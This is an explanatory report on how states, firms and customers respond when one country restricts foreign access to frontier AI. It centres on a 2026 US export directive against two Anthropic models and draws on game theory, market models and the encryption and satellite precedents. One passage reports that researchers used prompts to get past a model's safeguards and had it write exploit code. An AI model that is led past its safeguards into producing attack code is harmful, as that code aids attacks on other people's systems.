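# How other states and firms respond when one country restricts access to its frontier AI

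## What is a unilateral restriction on frontier AI, and who can respond to it?

A unilateral restriction is a limit that one state puts on foreign access to a technology without other supplier states agreeing to do the same. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption this way during the 1990s. It has restricted access to artificial intelligence this way since 2022, first by controlling the chips that train and run AI models and then, in June 2026, by controlling the use of two models.

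Those two were frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Firms in the United States and China make nearly all of them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls these two countries the producer states and all others, to varying degrees, dependent states. If one producer state restricts access, foreign users can, at least in principle, turn to the other's models. How much the restriction achieves then depends on foreign availability, which is the existence abroad of a product similar enough to the restricted one to defeat the restriction.

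### Chips, weights and access

A state can restrict the chips, the model's weights, or access to the running model, and each calls for a different kind of policing.

Advanced chips are physical goods that few firms make and customs officers can count. The weak point in restricting them is that a developer can use a chip without owning it. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in a third country without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave this as the reason for its newest rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

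Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission or servers. Controls have little effect on such models because copying costs almost nothing and no government can recall the copies. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with encryption. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and open-source code, and by 2000 Washington had largely dismantled its controls. The developer of a closed model already guards its weights for commercial reasons, so an added legal control mostly affects the developer's foreign staff.

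API access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the provider's servers. It is the easiest of these to cut off, because a provider can end it within hours. Cutting off only some people is much harder, because a provider sees a user's account and means of payment but not proof of nationality. People who keep their access can also pass on what they get. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

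Access controls also affect others sooner than chip controls do, which shapes how they react. Users lose a working tool the day the control takes effect, whereas a chip control slows a rival's training of models in later years.

### From chips to running models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. It has generally tightened these controls since then, but has also loosened some. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips to buyers in China.

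In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, which put closed model weights under export control for the first time. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The rule also sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to chips, countries under arms embargoes got almost no access, and the rest faced caps on the computing power they could import. Industry objected, and so did allies in the middle tier.

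In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most of it, including the entry for model weights, was not formally removed until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule that removed it also added a licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The control on weights therefore still existed on paper in June 2026, but the government relied on other powers when it acted against Anthropic.

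### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, a San Francisco AI developer, released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

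It was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026). Lutnick's letter instead required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text News Times carried from Bloomberg in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An individual is a foreign person, roughly, if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a German engineer on a work visa in California, and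 Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The order legally restricted foreigners' access, but in practice American customers lost both models in the same hour as French ones. This makes the episode hard to use as a test of theories about foreign cut-offs.

The government gave its reasons gradually. Lutnick wrote of a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave no details. A report from Amazon had triggered the order. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing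 how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the fullest public defence of the order, which came from David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead on AI. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export control was a last resort against a bypass that could make a cyber weapon work.

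Anthropic disputed most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. This is a fairly good foreign-availability argument, but the tests were Anthropic's own and covered only the technique in Amazon's report. The company also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the tests do not show that a foreign user could have replaced it with Kimi.

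Whether it matters that a capability is available elsewhere depends on how a government decides what to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government considers whether a model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, regardless of who else has it. Anthropic argued on the basis of incremental risk. A capability-based control would cover nearly every frontier model, but Hoefer offers a serious defence of it. Nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

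An earlier dispute between Anthropic and the US government made the reasons for the order harder for outsiders to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. Some observers saw the order as a continuation of that dispute. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a more mundane explanation: officials wanted a safety intervention, export control was the only tool immediately available, and export control works by nationality. This fits the public record better than any plan to cut off allies.

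The US lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list held more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption restored access for a German analyst at an approved American company, but not for a German company. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

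Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short.

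### OpenAI and the request that was not an order

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked its main competitor, OpenAI, to hold back an unreleased model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, while publicly objecting to the arrangement. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued against making such a process the long-term default and listed "global partners" among those who would not get access. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it.

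A White House official denied that this was a licence, telling reporters that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that a request means something different to a firm that has just seen a competitor lose its best product. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The legal label makes little difference to users abroad, because a formal order and a request each delayed a model, and users could not see the criteria in either case.

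### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce cited two legal powers in its letter to Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for extending controls on that basis to every foreign person worldwide.

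It is also unclear whether someone who types a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but the user of a hosted model never sees its weights or code. Commerce would probably respond that a foreign laboratory can extract some of a model's abilities from its replies, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this possibility should not make access a controlled release, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code (the form of a program that a machine runs) even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it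 to source code.

Rozenshtein is less critical of the government and calls the legal framework at least facially plausible. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would support a control on certain dangerous outputs. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those outputs, a point the parties disputed. A bill then pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think Commerce already had that power.

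Legion LegalTech, a US customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The directive had taken effect long before then, because Anthropic complied within hours despite the doubtful legal basis. A foreign government planning for the next cut-off has to prepare to lose access that quickly.

### Who can respond

| Actor | What it wants | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting state | To keep a capability from adversaries without sinking its own firms | Tighten, exempt partners, lift |
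| Restricted firm | Sales, foreign staff at their desks, predictable rules | Comply, add safeguards, bargain, sue |
| Rival firms in the same state | The restricted firm's customers, but not its treatment | Sell to them; clear releases with officials first |
| Developers abroad | Customers, and independence from foreign inputs | Cut prices, publish weights, move into the gap |
| Other supplier states | Security, sales and bargaining power, in varying mixtures | Join, stay out, restrict in turn |
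| Customers | A tool that will still work next month | Wait, switch, keep a second supplier ready |
| Allied states with no frontier developer | Assured access, above all for cyber defence | Seek guarantees, hedge, build |
| Adversary states | The capability, by any route | Buy elsewhere, rent, distil, steal, build |
| Researchers | Access to the models they work on | Stay, change employer, emigrate |

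China is both the adversary that US controls target and the other main supplier of frontier AI, so the US cannot treat denying access to AI and maintaining market share as separate matters. Backfill occurs when a supplier outside the restriction sells to customers whom restricted suppliers may not serve. Chinese developers are the obvious candidates to do this.

Interests also conflict within the restricting state. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing weeks before the order, at a valuation above $900 billion. Legion LegalTech alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers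 needed to repair the safeguards, and would over time make it harder for American laboratories to recruit abroad. Allied governments began protesting within days but had no vote in the decision. On their own, they can adopt an anti-coercion policy, meaning measures taken in advance so that a foreign cut-off would hurt less.

### Displacement, substitution and parallel reaction

Displacement is the move of customers and sales from restricted firms to existing suppliers elsewhere. Suppose a software company in Warsaw had built its code review around Fable 5, lost it on 12 June and signed with Moonshot the week after. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned of this on a larger scale, forecasting that the limits threatened to hand Chinese rivals a victory in foreign sales, but it did not measure sales. If the Warsaw company had instead gone back to an older Anthropic model or switched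 to OpenAI, the sale would have stayed American and would not count as displacement. Moving also has a switching cost, which is the money, time or risk involved in changing supplier. The Warsaw company would have had to rewrite prompts, repeat tests and perhaps go through a new security review, even though the outage turned out to last less than three weeks.

Substitution happens when a party that is cut off, or fears being cut off, builds a replacement. Fear alone can be enough, as it was with GPS. The United States degraded the civilian signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put in the tens of billions of dollars. A satellite system takes many years to build, whereas displacement can happen in a week because the other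 product already exists.

A parallel reaction is a restriction that another state adopts after the first state restricts access, whether to join it, copy it or retaliate. The most obvious candidate is China's draft controls of 16 October 2026. They came four months after the US directive, but the timing alone doesn't show that they were a response to it.

### Best responses

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and a few of its terms help to sort these reactions. A best response is the choice that serves an actor best, given what the others do. Two actors' moves are strategic complements if one doing more makes the other want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other want to do less. (The word "substitutes" here has nothing to do with building a replacement.)

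The same act can be either, as an example with invented numbers shows. States A and B both supply a model that an adversary wants. If A sells, the adversary can get the model from A, so a restriction by B denies it nothing and costs B 2 in lost sales. If A restricts, B is the only supplier left. Restricting then costs B more, say 3, but denies the adversary the model. The table gives B's net gain from restricting instead of selling, for different values that B might place on denial.

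| Value B places on denial | If A sells | If A restricts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | −2 | +2 |

In the top row, B cares only about sales. A's restriction makes B keener to sell, so the two states' restrictions are strategic substitutes, and B backfills. In the middle row, A's restriction pushes B towards restricting, so the restrictions are strategic complements, but the push is too weak and B keeps selling. An observer who saw only those sales would wrongly conclude that B did not care about the adversary. In the bottom row, B shares A's fear of the adversary, and its best response to A's restriction is to restrict as well.

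The opposite mistake is to count B's restriction as a response to A's just because it came later. B may have its own reasons to restrict, such as keeping its best techniques from foreign competitors, that make the gain positive in both columns. It would then restrict whatever A did.

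## What does industrial economics predict about market share?

The example of states A and B used an invented number for the cost of lost sales. Economists can derive this cost from the quality and prices of the rival products and the cost of changing supplier. They can use the same method to work out under what conditions a restricted firm regains its customers after a restriction ends.

### A leader, a free rival and a ban

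Suppose two suppliers serve a market abroad with models of different quality (these numbers are also invented). A leading firm in the restricting state sells access to a model of quality 10, and a rival elsewhere offers a free open-weight model of quality 7. Neither model has running costs. Users differ in how much they care about quality, measured by a taste t that is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Someone who wants help with emails might have a taste near 0, and a bank looking for flaws in its own software might have a taste near 1. A user with taste t values a model of quality s at t × s and picks the model with the highest value minus price.

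If the leader charges a price p, a user with taste t gets 10t − p from the leader's model and 7t from the free one. Users choose the leader's model when t is above p/3, so the leader sells to a share 1 − p/3 of all users and earns p × (1 − p/3). Its best price is 1.5, at which it serves half the market and earns 0.75. The leader can charge only for the gap between the two models, because users can have the first 7 units of quality free. For any gap g, its best price is g/2, its share is one half and its profit is g/4.

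Now the leader's government bans foreign use. The leader's foreign profit falls from 0.75 to zero. Users with tastes below 0.5 were already using the free model and lose nothing. The others switch to the free model, and a user with taste t loses 3t − 1.5, for a total loss of 0.375. The user with a taste of 1 loses 1.5, so the harm falls mainly on those who most need the best model.

If the ban ends and nothing else has changed, the leader regains its earlier market share and profit. If the rival improved to 8 during the ban, the gap is now 2, so the returning leader charges 1, serves half the market and earns 0.5. Its market share has fully recovered, but its profit is a third lower than before the ban, so market share alone would understate the damage.

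Suppose each user also faces a switching cost of 0.5 to come back. A user now returns only if 2t is greater than p + 0.5. The leader has to cut its price to 0.75, and it still wins back only 0.375 of the market and earns 0.28.

| Situation | Leader's price | Leader's share | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| During the ban | none | 0 | 0 |
| After: rival improved to 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
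| After: rival still at 7, switching cost 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| After: rival at 8 and switching cost 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.28 |

The leader can lose more after a ban than during it. In a one-period ban, the leader loses 0.75. If the rival reached 8 because of the ban, the leader then loses 0.25 in every later period, and after three periods these later losses equal the loss during the ban.

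The rival's gain is an effect of the ban only if the rival would not have reached quality 8 without it. The leader may also improve. If it returns with a model of quality 11, the gap is 3 again and it earns 0.75, as before. The example also leaves out customers who switch to another firm in the restricting state, because it has only one supplier there.

A rival that gives its model away is also a special case. If it charged for the model and both firms set their best prices, it would earn about 0.19 before the ban and 1.75 during the ban, when it would have the market to itself. It could spend the extra earnings on a better model. A developer that publishes its weights gains users from a ban, but it has to get much of the money for its next model from other sources.

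### What makes a loss last

In the example, the rival's improvement and the switching cost were simply assumed. Both have causes, and some are stronger in AI than others.

One effect is learning from use. Chipmakers get more working chips from each wafer as they gain experience. An AI developer similarly learns which requests its model handles badly and can use those failures as training material. A ban on access shifts some of that experience to the rival. Open weights weaken the effect because a developer cannot see how people use copies on their own computers.

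Scale matters because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Suppose the leader's home and foreign markets are the same size, and its next model costs 1 unit to train. If the leader earns 1.5 units from both markets together, it can pay for the model, but if a ban leaves it with only the 0.75 from its home market, it has to borrow or wait. A ban can therefore narrow the gap by slowing the leader as well as by speeding up its rivals.

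A product has network effects if each user gets more from it when others use it too. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) models two firms in two countries that sell such products. The price buyers will pay for a good rises by b for every unit they expect others to buy, and m measures how closely the two goods substitute for each other. The equations imply that, at a given price, each extra unit the rival sells reduces the other firm's sales by m/(1 − b) units. If m is 0.5, the firm loses half a unit without network effects (b = 0) and a whole unit when b is 0.5. Network effects increase the loss because the product becomes less valuable to the remaining customers when others leave.

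Hashimzade and Sun designed their model for research subsidies and import taxes, so its results are only a rough guide to the effects of an export ban. For AI models, network effects probably come from complements, such as add-on software and staff with experience of using a particular model. These effects are likely to be weaker than for a messaging service, which people join to reach its other users.

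Switching costs protect the leader during a short ban, because a customer who would have to pay to leave and pay again to return may prefer to make do for a few weeks. If the ban lasts long enough that customers switch anyway, the same costs discourage them from coming back. The eighteen-day ban in June 2026 was short in this sense.

These effects depend on how close the rival was to begin with. If the rival improves by one point, the leader loses an eighth of its profit if the initial gap was 8, a third if it was 3, and all of it if it was 1. When the gap is no larger than the switching cost, no users return to the leader. But losses during the ban are larger when the rival is further behind. With a gap of 8, the leader loses 2 and its users lose 1, compared with 0.75 and 0.375 with a gap of 3.

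The gap also differs from task to task, which a single quality score doesn't show. In a British and American government test that Woodward and Rogoyski report, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. A customer that wants a model to test its defences faces a larger gap than one that wants document summaries.

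### Many firms, two countries

How much customers can switch between suppliers within the restricting state's industry depends on how many suppliers there are and where they are based. Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. US authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

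Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a concentration index of 1,149 for the use of frontier models on 20 July 2026, about the level of a market split equally among nine firms. The largest provider had 19% of use. Counting the organisations that develop frontier models, instead of measuring use, gives a lower index of about 490 for 2025.

The index is very different when calculated by country, rising from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. Two equal countries would score 5,000. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released up to July. A ban on one firm therefore leaves foreign customers with many alternatives, including some from the same country, while a ban on all of a producer state's firms leaves them with little more than the other producer state.

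The usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Its customers have chosen a service that makes changing models easy, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of a hospital or ministry tied to a single provider. The low index may also be temporary. Akimitsu cites Korinek and Vipra, who argue that economies of scale in computing power, data and talent push the market towards fewer developers.

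### Damaging the rival's industry

A ban on access withdraws the restricting state's own product, whereas chip controls make it harder for the other side to produce. In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) ask whether a country can become richer by lowering foreign productivity, which they call sabotage. For semiconductors, they find that US real income would fall if the foreign industry were partly damaged but rise if it were crippled.

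The reasoning starts from a standard trade model with two countries, Home and Foreign. Labour is the only input, competition keeps prices equal to costs, and whichever country can make a good more cheaply makes it for both. Suppose Home's controls raise Foreign's cost of making a good by 10%, but Foreign is still the cheaper producer. Foreign keeps making the good and Home pays 10% more for it, so the controls make Home poorer without moving any production.

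If the controls raise Foreign's costs above Home's, production of the good moves to Home. Demand for Home's workers rises, and so do their wages relative to Foreign's. An hour of Home's labour then buys more of what Home still imports, which economists call an improvement in the terms of trade. But Home makes the good less efficiently than Foreign did before the controls.

Whether this pays depends on how much less efficiently. For a small group of goods, the gain per good is roughly

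1/(1 + θ) × 1/(1 − Φ),

where Φ is the share of Home's spending that goes on imports and θ, the trade elasticity, measures how strongly trade responds to costs. The loss is the natural logarithm of Home's unit cost divided by Foreign's original one. For two equal countries Φ is one half. If θ is 4, the gain is 0.4, and crippling Foreign's production pays as long as Home's cost is less than about one and a half times Foreign's. If θ is 2, it pays up to almost twice Foreign's cost.

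For the semiconductor estimate, Liu and colleagues extend the model to let both countries make different varieties of the same good. In their figures, the United States imports 57% of its chips. With the higher trade elasticity, even severe damage to foreign chipmakers raises US income by less than a small improvement in foreign technology would. In that case, helping the foreign industry would be the better policy if income were the only aim.

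The result rests on the strong assumptions that sabotage costs nothing to carry out and that Foreign does not retaliate. The model also covers a single moment, so nobody learns from experience. Learning would give Home a further reason to sabotage, according to the paper, because Home would gain the experience that Foreign lost. But learning could work against Home if the damage pushed foreign firms to develop their own tools.

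A less obvious assumption is that Foreign means the whole rest of the world. In the chip estimate, crippling Foreign means replacing all of the 57% that the United States imports. But China had about 22% of the world semiconductor market, and controls that crippled only Chinese chipmakers could shift production to Taiwan and South Korea instead of the United States.

The warning against half-measures also assumes that prices equal costs, which is a poor description of frontier AI. In the example with two suppliers, suppose that chip controls hold the free rival down to 6 instead of 7. The gap widens to 4 and the leader's profit immediately rises from 0.75 to 1, while users lose 0.375. The restricting state gains from this half-measure if all the users are foreign, but loses 0.125 overall if they are its own citizens. A government considering controls on a rival's AI industry therefore has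 to ask how much its own people use that rival's models.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The US controls on encryption show what happens when a state lets its firms sell only weakened versions of their products abroad. Until late 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the US regulated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The Clinton administration then moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. It allowed some exports with 56-bit keys if the maker submitted a plan for products with key recovery, which gives someone other than the user a way to unlock the data.

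A web browser with a 40-bit key was good enough for many foreign users, but not for banks. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market for internet banking software, according to a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which advised the US government. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, but Brokat used its stronger encryption, the one feature its American competitors could not offer, to sell everything else.

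The fullest count of foreign alternatives came from a George Washington University study, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999). It found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. An earlier survey had found 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997.

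Foreign sellers used the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica in Estonia promised long keys and no back doors. Data Fellows in Finland told customers that its products were much more secure than American ones under export restrictions. Such advertising could hurt American sellers even when their products were adequate, since most buyers could not judge the strength of encryption themselves.

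American firms kept their customers by moving some of the work abroad to avoid the controls. Hoffman and colleagues name PGP, RSA and Sun among companies that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, so that they could ship products from countries with looser rules. Other US firms paired their own software with encryption from foreign partners. The subcommittee concluded that US policy had built up encryption skills in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel.

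This is good evidence of foreign availability but weaker evidence of lost market share. A count of products doesn't measure sales, and the subcommittee warned against using it to measure the harm. Part of the increase since 1997 came from better searching. Five of Mexico's six products were new to the list because the researchers found a company they had previously missed. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that opposed the controls, helped pay for the study. Demand was also growing everywhere with the internet, so foreign firms would have launched many of these products even without the controls.

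However, a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that US software firms still dominated world markets, at least at that point. The department argued that encryption controls could work very well because a core group of leading firms supplied much of the world's cryptography. It also noted that the new producers were mostly in countries that shared US security concerns.

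The two views are compatible. Most customers bought a browser or an operating system for other reasons and accepted the encryption that came with it. Customers who cared about security had the strongest reason to leave, and Brokat sold to them. In terms of the two-supplier example, the controls made the leader's product worse than the rival's for the users who valued quality most but left it better for most of the others, so total market share would have been slow to reflect the change.

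### Satellite controls from 1999

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite made by the American company Space Systems/Loral. American engineers helped to investigate, and Congress feared that they had also helped China's missile programme. In 1998 it put all commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, which had stopped covering them only about two years earlier. The change took effect in 1999 and lasted until November 2014.

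The US share of the satellite market fell soon afterwards, but estimates of the fall differ because they count different things. The trade magazine Via Satellite (2000) counted new contracts for commercial geostationary satellites. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* covered the manufacture of commercial communications satellites. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) covered all satellite manufacturing worldwide. Breaking Defense quotes an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for space commerce as a whole.

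| Source | US share before | US share after |
|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (first seven months of 2000) |
| The Space Review | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% (by 2008) |

Some of the sales that US firms lost are easy to trace to the controls. After 1999 Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to US export rules and gave more than six orders to European and Israeli firms, according to The Space Review. Arabsat, a regular customer of Lockheed Martin, chose the European manufacturer Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium. The French company Alcatel announced an "ITAR-free" satellite with no American parts, and its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004.

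Estimates of the loss vary widely. US space companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That was 17% of their foreign sales but only about 1% of all US space revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied for looser rules, put the loss at $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is more than three times as much per year.

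The government eventually agreed with much of the industry's case. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), a report by the Departments of Defense and State, found that the controls put US manufacturers at a disadvantage without noticeably benefiting national security, because comparable satellites were available elsewhere. No other spacefaring country treated all commercial satellites as weapons. The departments still wanted some control, since even ordinary satellites could give a less experienced country basic military communications. They proposed moving these satellites to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules and keeping a presumption of denial for China.

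The wait for a licence and the chance of a refusal bothered friendly buyers more than actual refusals, which were rare. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 partner countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and denied or returned 0.3%. In the two-supplier example, the wait and the risk of refusal work like a switching cost that recurs with every order.

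*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) disputes that the controls caused the decline. Its best evidence is that the US share of satellite manufacturing revenue began to recover around 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than in 1996–98, while the controls were still in force. Two years earlier, Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) had quoted the trade expert William Reinsch as saying, "This is market share that is permanently lost."

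Hoffner also questions the pre-1999 starting point. Manufacturers book a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order, so much of the revenue of 1996–98 came from orders in the early 1990s, when satellites were also under ITAR. The US had therefore built its strong position before 1999 under much the same kind of control. The fall in its share also coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, which may have contributed because it hit American ventures such as Iridium, Globalstar and Teledesic especially hard.

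The ITAR-free satellite was less of a threat than its advertising suggested. It sold mainly to customers who wanted to launch on Chinese rockets. Its maker, which had become Thales Alenia Space, had given it up by 2013, after State Department investigators found that the best-selling model contained American parts that US suppliers had shipped without the right licences.

These objections weaken the case against the controls but do not refute it. Booking revenue at launch cannot explain the drop in new contracts in 2000, although seven months of orders is a small sample for such expensive machines. The lost Chinese orders and Arabsat's choice do not depend on market-share statistics. The rise to 69% may also overstate the industry's recovery abroad if it includes satellites for the US government, which foreign firms had little chance of building. American firms probably lost some customers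 while the controls were in force, but the claim of a permanent loss was wrong.

The two-supplier example makes that recovery less surprising. An operator signs a new contract for each satellite, so its earlier purchases commit it only slightly, and it gains little when other operators buy the same make. Because switching costs and network effects are both weak, a manufacturer that pulls ahead in quality can win customers back even while the licensing burden remains.

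Market shares for finished satellites don't count American firms that made only parts. Under ITAR, a single US-made component could bring a whole European satellite under US re-export rules, so foreign manufacturers had a reason to avoid even trivial American parts. Hoffner reports that 257 respondents in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) said export rules had led foreign organisations to design out or avoid US products. A foreign software company that builds its product on an American AI model is in a similar position to a European satellite maker. If the US government cuts off the model, the company's customers lose the product too, and they may begin to ask which model a product uses before they buy it.

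## How did open-weight and foreign developers respond in 2026?

On 13 June 2026, the day after the US directive took Anthropic's two newest models off the market, the Beijing developer Z.ai announced the model GLM-5.2 and promised to publish its weights. Chinese developers had been publishing weights long before the directive, and knowing their usual reasons helps in judging how much of their behaviour that summer was a response to it.

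### Why a trailing developer gives its model away

A developer with the second-best model gives up little by making it free. In the invented example with models of quality 10 and 7, the rival would earn only 0.19 by charging for its model. The leader loses more, because its profit falls from about 1.10 to 0.75 when the rival makes its model free.

Free models can also help a company that sells something else. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that open-source software worked similarly in the 1990s. Free web-server software helped create the commercial internet, and firms then made money from the databases and cloud services that websites needed.

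Publishing weights limits the developer's own prices too. Any company with enough chips can host the model and sell access to it, so the price cannot stay far above the cost of renting the chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer that publishes its weights, still took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, but made a loss, according to Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*.

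In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights attract users, who help improve the models, which then attract more users. By March 2026, developers had published over 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen. Luong leaves open whether Chinese firms chose openness as a strategy or adapted to circumstances, such as a chip shortage and domestic customers' reluctance to pay for software.

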